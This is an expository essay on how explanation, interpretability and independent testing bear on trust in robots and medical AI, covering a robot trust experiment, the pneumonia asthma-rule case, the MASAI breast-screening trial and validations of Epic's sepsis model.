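The contrast is narrower than it first appears, because the planner and the network were equally successful over the five bottles together, and the network's advantage concerns the hardest lock. The display of forces also explained little, since it showed the touch network's inputs but not how the network used them to choose the next action. Someone who sees the gripper's palm turn red learns that it is pressing hard, but not why the robot should then pinch rather than twist. The experiment compared a readable account of the planner with a display of the network's inputs, and a better explanation of the network might have done more for trust.

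The display of steps can also omit what caused a particular decision, so it is only partly faithful even when it shows the sequence accurately. If the touch network changes the choice from a push to a pinch, the display shows the pinch but not the touch reading that caused the change.

The steps and the display of forces might help people correct errors in different ways. If a force sensor failed and read zero however hard the gripper pressed, a person watching the steps might notice that the robot kept pushing when it should twist. The display of forces would help more with diagnosis, because the palm would stay green while the gripper was visibly squeezing the cap. The display that did less for trust could therefore be the one a repair technician needs. Edmonds and colleagues did not ask anyone to find a fault, and their prediction task used only a successful attempt. Their results show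 that people who had seen the steps could follow the robot when it worked, which should help them notice when it goes wrong.

### Was the extra trust warranted?

All five groups watched the same videos, so the robot's performance can't account for the differences in their trust ratings. But this also means the robot was no better at opening bottles for the people who rated it 82 than for those who rated it 72, so the extra trust may have been unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense.

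The higher ratings may have been reasonable. Every participant had seen only one success and one failure, which is little evidence. Those who could also see the planned steps might have noticed that the plan was sensible and concluded that the failure was a slip. If so, the explanation gave them real evidence of the robot's ability, which justified a higher rating. But the steps may have impressed people simply because they looked orderly, which would have produced the same ratings.

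Jacovi and colleagues propose making a system worse and seeing whether trust falls. That test would help to decide between these readings. The researchers who tested the robot already had worse versions of it. They could have shown the same display of steps while the planner worked alone on the pinch lock, where it did badly, and checked whether people's ratings dropped. If trust stayed at 82, the display would be hazardous because it would lead people to trust a robot that performed poorly on this lock.

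The wording of the question also limits the result. Participants rated whether the robot "has the ability" to open a bottle, and someone who had just watched it succeed once could fairly answer 100 without being willing to let it manage someone's heart medication. Lee and See hold that trust requires vulnerability, and the participants had nothing to lose if the robot failed, so on that account their ratings reflect a belief about competence more than trust in the full sense. Participants also didn't have to decide whether to use the robot, so the experiment can't show whether higher ratings lead to better decisions.

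### How much performance matters

To judge how important explanation is, one needs to know how much trust depends on whether a robot works. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) statistically combined the results of earlier studies. Across studies that measured correlations, a robot's performance, including its reliability and its rate of failures and false alarms, had a correlation of 0.34 with trust. Its other attributes, such as personality, closeness to the person and resemblance to a human, had a correlation of only 0.03.

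In experiments where researchers changed something about the robot and compared groups, better performance raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations. Attributes had an effect of 0.47 and mattered more than they did in the correlational studies. The performance figure comes from only two experiments and the attributes figure from eight, so the gap between them is uncertain.

The group that saw both of the bottle robot's displays rated it 10.9 points higher than the group that saw none, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations on the same scale. The size of an effect depends on how big a change the researchers made, so this result does not show that explanation matters almost as much as performance. Going from no display to two live ones is a large change in explanation, and there is no way to say what change in reliability would match it. Hancock and colleagues also give no separate estimate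 for explanation. But the comparison does show that explanation can substantially affect ratings when performance stays the same. Research on AI systems more generally also finds a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it.

Later reviews still treat performance as a major influence on trust. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, which updates the 2011 analysis, confirms its division of causes into the robot, the person and the context, and adds further factors within each. *A Meta-Analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by McKenna and colleagues, recommends improving performance in situations where users are unsure how reliable the robot will be. The students were in a similar position after one success and one failure. Explanations may also have the most influence in this position, since people with a long record to go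 on have less need to guess the robot's reliability from its plan.

Explanation can't replace reliability, as a case from the Iraq war shows. According to Hancock and colleagues, the American military deployed a robot called SWORD in Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they didn't trust it to be safe. A display of the robot's planned steps might have warned them of some movements, but it would not have repaired the malfunctions, which the soldiers were right to want fixed first.

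### Varying the system as well as the explanation

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) varied both the quality of a system and its explanation in a simulated loan office. Participants dealt with one program that was right about 90% of the time and another that was right about 65% of the time. They received either no explanation, a list of the most important factors, a more detailed account, or an interactive explanation that they could question. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with the list, 3.87 with the detailed account and 4.22 with the interactive explanation.

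The study had only 15 participants, fewer than four for each kind of explanation, so one unusually trusting person could noticeably shift a group's average. Sunny gives average trust for each kind of explanation but not for each program, so it is unclear whether accuracy or explanation influenced trust more. Participants were more accepting of the bad program when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning. If a larger study confirmed this, it would be a clear example of explanation protecting a system from deserved distrust.

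Performance can also mislead people, because their trust depends on how well they think a system performs. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review a simulated program that located objects in images. Some participants only marked its answers as right or wrong, while others also corrected the position of the boxes it drew. Those who made corrections trusted the program less and thought it less accurate. All the participants thought it got worse over time, although its accuracy never changed. In a second task, people adjusted which words the program treated as important for identifying a text's topic, a judgment that is partly a matter of opinion. Correcting the program did not lower trust in this task, and people thought it was improving when it wasn't.

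So asking people to repair a system's errors can itself reduce their trust, perhaps because each correction makes them look closely at a mistake. That would be useful if they trusted the system too much, but if the system is nearly always right, lower trust could lead the people who maintain it to override good outputs.

Trust ratings may also miss the most valuable effect of telling people what a robot is doing. In *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco summarises a 2013 experiment by Desai and colleagues on robots that give their operators feedback. The feedback did not change the operators' trust, but it made them better at deciding when to leave control to the robot and when to take over. It also increased their workload and made them switch between modes of control more often. Yanco therefore recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing.

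## How a readable pneumonia model exposed its own error

In the mid-1990s, a team of doctors and computer scientists, many of them in Pittsburgh, found a fault in a group of programs for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. They found it because one of the programs was readable, and people now often cite the case as an argument for transparent models in medicine.

The project aimed to cut costs safely. In 1987 pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States and cost over $3 billion. Patients with mild cases could recover at home if doctors could reliably identify them. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on the records of 9,847 patients from 78 hospitals and tested them on another 4,352. The records held 46 facts about each patient from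 around the time of admission, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died in hospital.

One of the eight models was a set of if-then rules that a program had extracted from the records. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives a typical rule, that a patient younger than 23 with blood oxygen above a certain level is at low risk. A stranger rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

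The computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on the project's neural network. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the team asked the doctors about this rule at their next meeting. The doctors said it was probably a true pattern. They consider asthma a serious risk for someone with pneumonia, so hospitals probably admitted asthmatics at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. Asthmatics probably also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. The care worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients.

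The rule therefore matched the records, but it was dangerous as a guide to admissions because a program that followed it might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that was keeping them alive.

The neural network was the most accurate model, and the team concluded that it must have learned the same pattern, although nobody could read it to check. They knew of ways to repair it, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients. But *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the team was more worried about errors it hadn't found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get unusually aggressive care, and the network might have learned that pregnancy is protective.

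The team instead chose logistic regression, which gives each factor a weight and adds up the weights. This model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

### How much accuracy the team gave up

The usual measure of accuracy in this case is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick at random one patient who died and one who survived. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the higher risk to the one who died. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. (The curve in question plots the share of deaths a model catches against its share of false alarms, as the threshold for raising an alarm changes.)

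Caruana and colleagues report that the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the other, larger set, its AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

The accuracy lost by using a readable model is probably smaller than the first gap. The same figures appear in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, where Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used a database of 2,287 patients to predict severe complications and intensive care as well as death. Their logistic regression scored 0.774 after training on 1,601 patients, but 0.829 after training on 800. They suggest that the method of choosing variables may have caused the drop. A set of 35 readable rules scored 0.851 on the same test, and the network's 0.863 was not significantly better.

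On the larger set, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared the models by a different measure, the death rate among patients each model predicted would survive. All eight models were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers estimated that distinguishing logistic regression from the others would take about 450,000 test cases on average.

None of these tests could have revealed the asthma problem. The asthmatics in the test records had received the same prompt care as those in the training records, so a model scored better if it ranked them as low risk.

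### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the larger set of records about twenty years later with a method that was meant to be both accurate and readable. It gives each factor its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves. Statisticians call this a generalized additive model, or GAM. The version with some pairs of factors added is a GA2M:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

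Here *p* is the probability that the patient dies, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of death. The constant *β*₀ sets the baseline. Each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one factor, such as age, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a surface for two factors together. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no surfaces.

The curves can take any shape that fits the data. For age, the curve is flat and low until about 50, climbs steeply from the late sixties and levels off at around 90. The pairs capture effects that two separate curves can't. For instance, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer the youngest are at the highest risk. The learning program fits the single curves first, then looks for pairs that reduce the remaining error. It kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, which gave a model of 56 terms.

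To get one patient's risk, a doctor finds the patient's value on each graph, reads off the score and adds the scores to the baseline. The table shows this calculation for an 86-year-old asthmatic with a very high fever. The scores for age and fever come from the published model. The asthma score is invented, as is the assumption that everything else adds up to zero.

| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline (about 10% of patients die) | −2.20 |
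| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.40 |
| All other terms | 0.00 |
| Total | −1.25 |

The formula *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−total)) converts the total to a 22% probability of death. Each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. Like the bank's scorecard, the table is a faithful explanation.

The readable model was also slightly more accurate than the opaque ones in the comparison. LogitBoost, like a random forest, is opaque and built from many decision trees. Caruana and colleagues also tested the same methods on a much bigger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For this they used almost 200,000 training patients and nearly 4,000 factors.

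| Method | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM (single curves) | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M (curves and pairs) | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana describes the new model as about as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s. The readmission model is much harder to read. It has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six that added most to each patient's risk. This lets a doctor follow one prediction, but probably nobody will look through all the graphs for another error like the asthma rule.

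### Other suspect patterns and how to edit them

The asthma pattern reappeared in the new model, along with others that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, and Caruana later added heart disease. As with asthma, the likely reason is that people with these conditions reach a doctor sooner and get more aggressive treatment. The old rule-based model had no rules about chest pain or heart disease. Reading it had revealed the asthma error, but similar errors went unnoticed for two decades.

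Some of the odd shapes came from the way hospitals kept records. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and when the researchers looked into it, they found no patients in that range. The database had recorded every normal heart rate as zero, the same code it used for a missing measurement. In the slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) also notes that the model predicted a lower risk at age 105 than at 95. Very few patients were that old, so this is probably noise. Risk also jumped at about 67, perhaps because retirement changes people's insurance and activity, and again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat the very old differently.

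An expert can edit a term by deleting it or by redrawing its graph. Deleting the asthma term stops asthma from affecting anyone's score, and raises the predicted risk for the patient in the table from 22% to 30%. Every term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the model's baseline. The expert could instead redraw the graph so that asthma adds to the risk. Changing the score from −0.40 to +0.40 would raise the same patient's predicted risk to 39%.

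Caruana warns against a similar-sounding third option, removing asthma from the data before training. Retraining the model without a factor changes the curves for related factors. The scores for wheezing or chronic lung disease might then absorb part of the asthma effect, and the error would remain where nobody thought to look for it.

### Who found, explained and fixed the error

Because the rule was readable, common sense was enough to find the error. As Caruana points out, nobody needs a medical background to doubt that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

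The model showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but it could not show why asthmatics had died less often. The records listed what doctors found when patients arrived but not how they treated them, so they didn't show who had received intensive care. The doctors attributed the lower death rate to intensive care because they knew from experience how hospitals treat asthmatics, but this was still an informed guess. Caruana and colleagues only suspect the same cause for chest pain and lung disease, and they recommend investigating it.

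This limit applies to any faithful explanation of a model. The explanation describes how the model turns facts into a prediction, but the cause of an error may lie outside both the model and its data. In this case, readability helped people find and fix the error, but they worked out its cause themselves.

Correcting the error takes only a moment, because it means changing one number in the logistic regression. But the right number can't be learned from the records, which contain no asthmatics whom doctors treated as ordinary patients, so someone has to choose it by medical judgement. The usual test, scoring the model on the old records, can't confirm the choice either. The edited model will probably score a little worse, because asthmatics in those records really did survive more often.

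### Was the model wrong, or the plan for using it?

The philosopher Alex John London disputed the usual moral of this story in 2019, as part of a wider argument that medicine should judge opaque systems by testing them. In London's view, the model had made no error, because it predicted who would die under the care that hospitals were already giving, and asthmatics were at lower risk under that care. The mistake was to use a model of deaths under treatment to decide who needs treatment. Hospitals could instead have used it to find groups who needed more help than they were getting.

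Caruana agrees with much of this, saying that an insurer forecasting deaths should keep the asthma term because it makes the forecast more accurate, while a hospital deciding on admissions should change it. As a remedy, Caruana wants models that experts can read and edit, whereas London wants developers to work out which decisions a dataset can support, test the system on those decisions and forbid its use for others. London adds that readable models can lead people to mistake a plausible association for a cause and act on it.

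London's best point is that treatment influenced every outcome in the records, not just those of patients with asthma. Doctors treat patients differently depending on age, other illnesses and much else, so every curve in the model shows risk under the care that such patients usually got. Correcting the asthma term fixes the most obvious case, but the model still doesn't predict what would happen to people at home. An expert who has edited three or four absurd terms might trust the rest too much.

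### Would anyone have noticed without reading the model?

Ambrosino and colleagues warned in 1995 that their records covered only hospital patients, so any model built on them assumed that people at low risk in hospital would be no worse off at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues stated the same assumption in 1997. Sending patients home or to hospital at random would have given ideal data, but they rejected this as unethical. Neither paper mentions the asthma rule.

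The team did at least part of the careful task definition that London recommends, and it produced a warning but didn't identify which patients were in danger. If they had followed London's advice strictly, they could not have used these records for admissions, and asthmatics would have been safe. But they kept the assumption for practical reasons and planned to test it later. The asthma rule identified a specific group of patients who might die if the team relied on that assumption, which is much harder to set aside than a general caveat.

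Better data would have helped only somewhat. The database that Cooper, Abraham and colleagues used in 2005 included people treated at home. Their neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and only five of these had a serious outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. Any asthmatics whom the network wrongly classified as safe to treat at home could have been among those 132 and been counted as successes.

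A clinical trial might have revealed the harm. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues proposed one in which only some doctors would have the program's advice. Those doctors might have balked at advice to send an asthmatic home, which would have exposed the error without any explanation of the advice. If they had followed it, the evidence would have been patients who got sicker or died, perhaps too few for anyone to notice a pattern.

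Someone could also have tested the neural network with less work by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predictions. Checking all 46 factors this way would take an afternoon and require no access to the network's inner workings. Checking combinations is harder, since there are 1,035 pairs and 15,180 sets of three.

Someone who never read a model could therefore probably have found the asthma error by looking for it, but the rule revealed it when nobody was looking. The argument for readable models is strongest for errors that nobody has thought of, although the twenty-year delay over chest pain shows that a readable model can fail to reveal those too.

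### Does transparency cost accuracy?

In both the bank example and the citizens' juries, systems that explained more were assumed to be less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data form a table of meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure. For example, American courts use COMPAS, a secret commercial formula with more than 130 inputs, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A model with three rules about age and past crimes is just as accurate.

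A model with more inputs is also more likely to receive a wrong one. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain a mistake (73% with exactly 130 independent entries). By contrast, a judge can check a three-rule model in seconds.

Rudin also argues that readability can raise accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading its models, noticing faults in the data and correcting them. The missing heart rates in the pneumonia records are the same kind of fault. Comparisons of algorithms on fixed data miss this benefit because nobody can correct the data along the way.

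In work on fairness and interpretability, Agarwal proves within a formal framework that any simple classifier can be replaced by a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. This is compatible with Rudin's claim that the improvement is often too small to matter in practice, because the proof establishes only that a better complex model exists.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested both sides of the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They trained readable and opaque models to predict which Portuguese students would fail and the value of houses near Seattle. The two kinds performed similarly on general measures of accuracy. The opaque models did better only on a measure suited to scarce resources, such as the share of correct predictions among the 25% of students ranked most at risk. That measure matters to a school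 that can afford tutors for only a quarter of its students. Whether there is a trade-off can therefore depend on the measure chosen, and a small difference in overall accuracy may hide a larger one on the measure that matters for a particular use.

Their other finding is a bigger problem for Rudin's argument. People were no better at predicting a readable model's output for a given case, or at identifying the factor that had mattered most, than they were with an opaque model. When shown a decision tree, many named the factor at the top, whether or not it was the most important. Users may not understand a model even if an expert can, in principle, read it.

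But Bell and colleagues did not ask anyone to find a fault. Someone could predict the pneumonia model's outputs fairly well without learning that it treats asthma as protective. The pneumonia team also had time to discuss a single odd rule with doctors. Bell and colleagues' study is good evidence that readable models don't automatically help everyday users, but weaker evidence about experts checking a model before anyone uses it.

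For tables of data, it makes sense to train a readable model and an opaque one on the same records and compare them, as Caruana and colleagues did. The bank's records of income and missed payments form such a table, so the bank should check whether a better readable model could match the 5% error rate before it accepts the opaque program. These comparisons date from 2022 or earlier, so they can't show whether newer opaque methods are now more accurate than readable ones.

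Rudin's claim about images is more cautious. A single pixel in an X-ray means nothing by itself, so there is no short list of meaningful facts to build curves from. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains there and argues only that designers can make them readable in some ways without losing accuracy. For text, designers hardly have a choice between readable and opaque models, because the programs that can summarise a patient's notes or answer a doctor's question in 2026 are huge neural networks, and no readable model comes close to matching them.

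## Trusting opaque medical systems on their test results

Even when nobody can follow how a medical program works, a hospital can test it on patients and count how often it is right. Several philosophers and computer scientists argue that good test results are reason enough to trust it, and that medicine has long worked this way.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, who disputed the usual lesson drawn from the asthma story, argued more generally in the same 2019 essay that doctors can rely on treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they knew from experience that the treatment helped.

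London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers know most of what makes a bridge stand or fall, so their explanations are a good guide to which bridges will stand. Medical knowledge of causes is patchy, and a plausible explanation can easily be false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements had higher rates of lung cancer and death than those who weren't.

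Doctors' judgement is often opaque too. A doctor who lowers a dose for an elderly patient with kidney disease may rely on associations that she couldn't explain and that an equally good colleague might not share. Researchers can at least measure and improve a program's accuracy. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that some benefit makes up for the lost accuracy.

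London would allow a program only for the decisions on which it has passed tests, which resembles the way regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test the program on data from several places and then compare it with standard care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients. Hospitals would keep checking its accuracy after they installed it.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a program's results probably carry over to a new hospital less dependably than a drug's. An aspirin tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, but a program's inputs depend on how each hospital keeps its records and when its staff order tests.

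### Reliability without transparency

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave this position a basis in the theory of knowledge in 2021. Their computational reliabilism, which Durán and Pozzi later contrasted with transparency, starts from an older idea, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can justifiably believe that there is a cow in the field without knowing how vision works. In the same way, a doctor can justifiably believe the output of an opaque system if the system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma count four kinds of evidence for that:

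- Verification and validation: checks that the program does its calculations correctly and that its outputs match real cases.
- Robustness analysis: checks that its results hold up when the inputs or assumptions change.
- The history of earlier implementations, both successful and unsuccessful.
- The knowledge of experts who build such systems and assess their results.

They hold that a justified belief is necessary but not sufficient for action, so a doctor need not act on every output of a reliable system. For example, a program may reliably predict that a patient has less than a year to live, but that doesn't settle whether the patient should have an operation.

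Max Shen, a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, makes a bolder claim. In *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022), interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, whereas being able to run the system at will is both. Shen starts from the idea that people trust a system to do something in particular, and calls this a contract. It states the task, the kind of data and what counts as success. How trustworthy the system is can then be written as a probability:

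P(system fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

Anyone who can run the system at will can test it on any task and any data, and can estimate this probability from the results without seeing inside, so interpretability isn't necessary. It also isn't sufficient for complex systems, because reading a program doesn't reliably reveal what it will do. Programmers test code they have already read, and some programs behave in ways nobody can work out without running them.

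This argument follows almost directly from Shen's definitions, but it is difficult to apply in practice. Shen accepts that the testing may take enormous effort, and describes a common mistake with early medical models, whose developers tested them on patients at one hospital and concluded that they would work at another. Developers can run a model as often as they like, but they still need data from the second hospital's patients to test whether it works there. Shen also grants that interpretability can help when people haven't fully specified what they want from a system. This is a large concession, because the pneumonia team had to read the rule about asthma before it thought to specify that asthmatics must not be sent home.

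### A breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, ranks breast screening and colonoscopy as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps. Much of the evidence on breast screening comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which tested a neural network called Transpara.

In standard Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard screening or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

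*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers screening found in each group and how much work it took. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

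| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The number of false alarms (recalls minus cancers found) was almost the same, at 772 in the AI group and 765 in the other.

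Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening finds. With AI support it was 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%, compared with 262 / (262 + 93), or 73.8%, for standard screening. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

The trial's main aim was only to show that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Since 18% is below the 20% limit, the trial achieved its aim. But the interval also includes zero difference between the groups, so the claim of "Fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is too strong.

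The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 or so were presumably tumours that a later screening would have found, or that would never have made the woman ill. Early detection may save a life if the tumour is dangerous, but it leads to needless treatment if the tumour is harmless. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thinks the gain is probably real, because most of the additional tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. However, the published results cover cancers and readings, not deaths.

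A hospital that uses Transpara as the trial did now has good justification for relying on it, even though nobody can say why a particular mammogram got a high score. The trial justifies using the software together with radiologists. At least one radiologist was meant to read every mammogram, so the results provide little evidence about letting the software screen women by itself. The trial also tested only version 1.7.0 of one product. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, which reports a later study, cautions that such gains depend on the tool and on how a clinic builds it into its screening.

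### A sepsis alarm that missed two cases in three

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals, offered them a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff if the risk is high.

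Epic kept the model's workings secret. This secrecy was the main obstacle to understanding the model, because the model was a form of logistic regression, the method the pneumonia team had chosen because it was easy to interpret.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals had already installed, on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of their 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

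The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709). It caught the other 843, so only about one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. Many of those 843 patients were already getting antibiotics. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, the group it could have helped most.

Epic replied that the study lacked the validation and tuning that a hospital needs to do before using the model (Tech Brew, 2021). Tuning can change the number of alerts, but if it only means choosing a different alert threshold, it can't raise the AUC, which depends on how the model ranks patients.

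In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explains that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis; he did not think it had miscalculated. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. It had in effect tested whether the model could predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, whereas a hospital needs a warning about patients whose sepsis doctors haven't recognised yet.

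### Why the model failed

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the timing mattered by calculating the AUC in three ways for 77,582 stays at the same hospital.

| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 |
| Only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 |
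| Only scores from before that point and before doctors ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 |

The last figure is no better than guessing. In 85% of cases, doctors had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis, so the model's apparent accuracy came mostly from scores calculated after doctors had begun to act.

These figures are a problem for computational reliabilism because the same model looks reliable or useless depending on how its task is described. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It makes sense for a hospital to choose the description that fits its purpose. An early warning has to come before doctors act, so the relevant figure is 0.47.

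Kamran and colleagues suspect that the model's predictions relied on the doctors' own judgments. Antibiotic orders were among its inputs, and a model that raises a patient's score after a doctor orders antibiotics will look accurate even though the doctor learns nothing new from it. Another possible cause is that the records hold less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model.

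To separate the two, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic facts and past visits, but no doctors' orders. When they excluded scores from after doctors began to act, the simple model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Lack of early information could therefore account for much of the Epic model's drop. Its larger drop fits the suspicion that it relied on the doctors, but doesn't prove that it did.

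The tests clearly showed the failure but left its cause uncertain. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes researchers analysing scores that the hospital's system had already produced. They could have compared scores for the same patient with and without an antibiotic order if they had been able to run the model at will, or looked up the weight on antibiotics if Epic had published the model.

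### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company began work on it in February 2021, four months before Wong, Otles and colleagues published their results, so their study can't have prompted it.

Epic adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis and let each hospital train the model on its own past patients. It also replaced the logistic regression with a large set of decision trees, which is harder to interpret even for someone with full access. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication among the inputs of the new version, along with laboratory results, vital signs and procedures.

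*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. For comparison, the researchers set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
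|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one beat it at every site. The new version also did well on the test that had revealed the old one's weakness. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 on only the scores given before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

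False alarms remain a serious problem. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. The study left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage. They accounted for 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

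Epic changed the definition, the algorithm and the training data at the same time, and all four health systems had trained the model on their own patients, so the comparison can't show which change helped most. The repair worked even though nobody outside Epic had established the cause of the fault, and the new model is harder to interpret than the old one.

### What makes a test result trustworthy

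Someone other than the seller needs to repeat the test. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outsiders found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which puts Epic's own figures at the top of the range. For the second version, Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86, and the four health systems broadly confirmed this. Hospitals could not tell which of Epic's two sets of figures to believe until somebody checked them.

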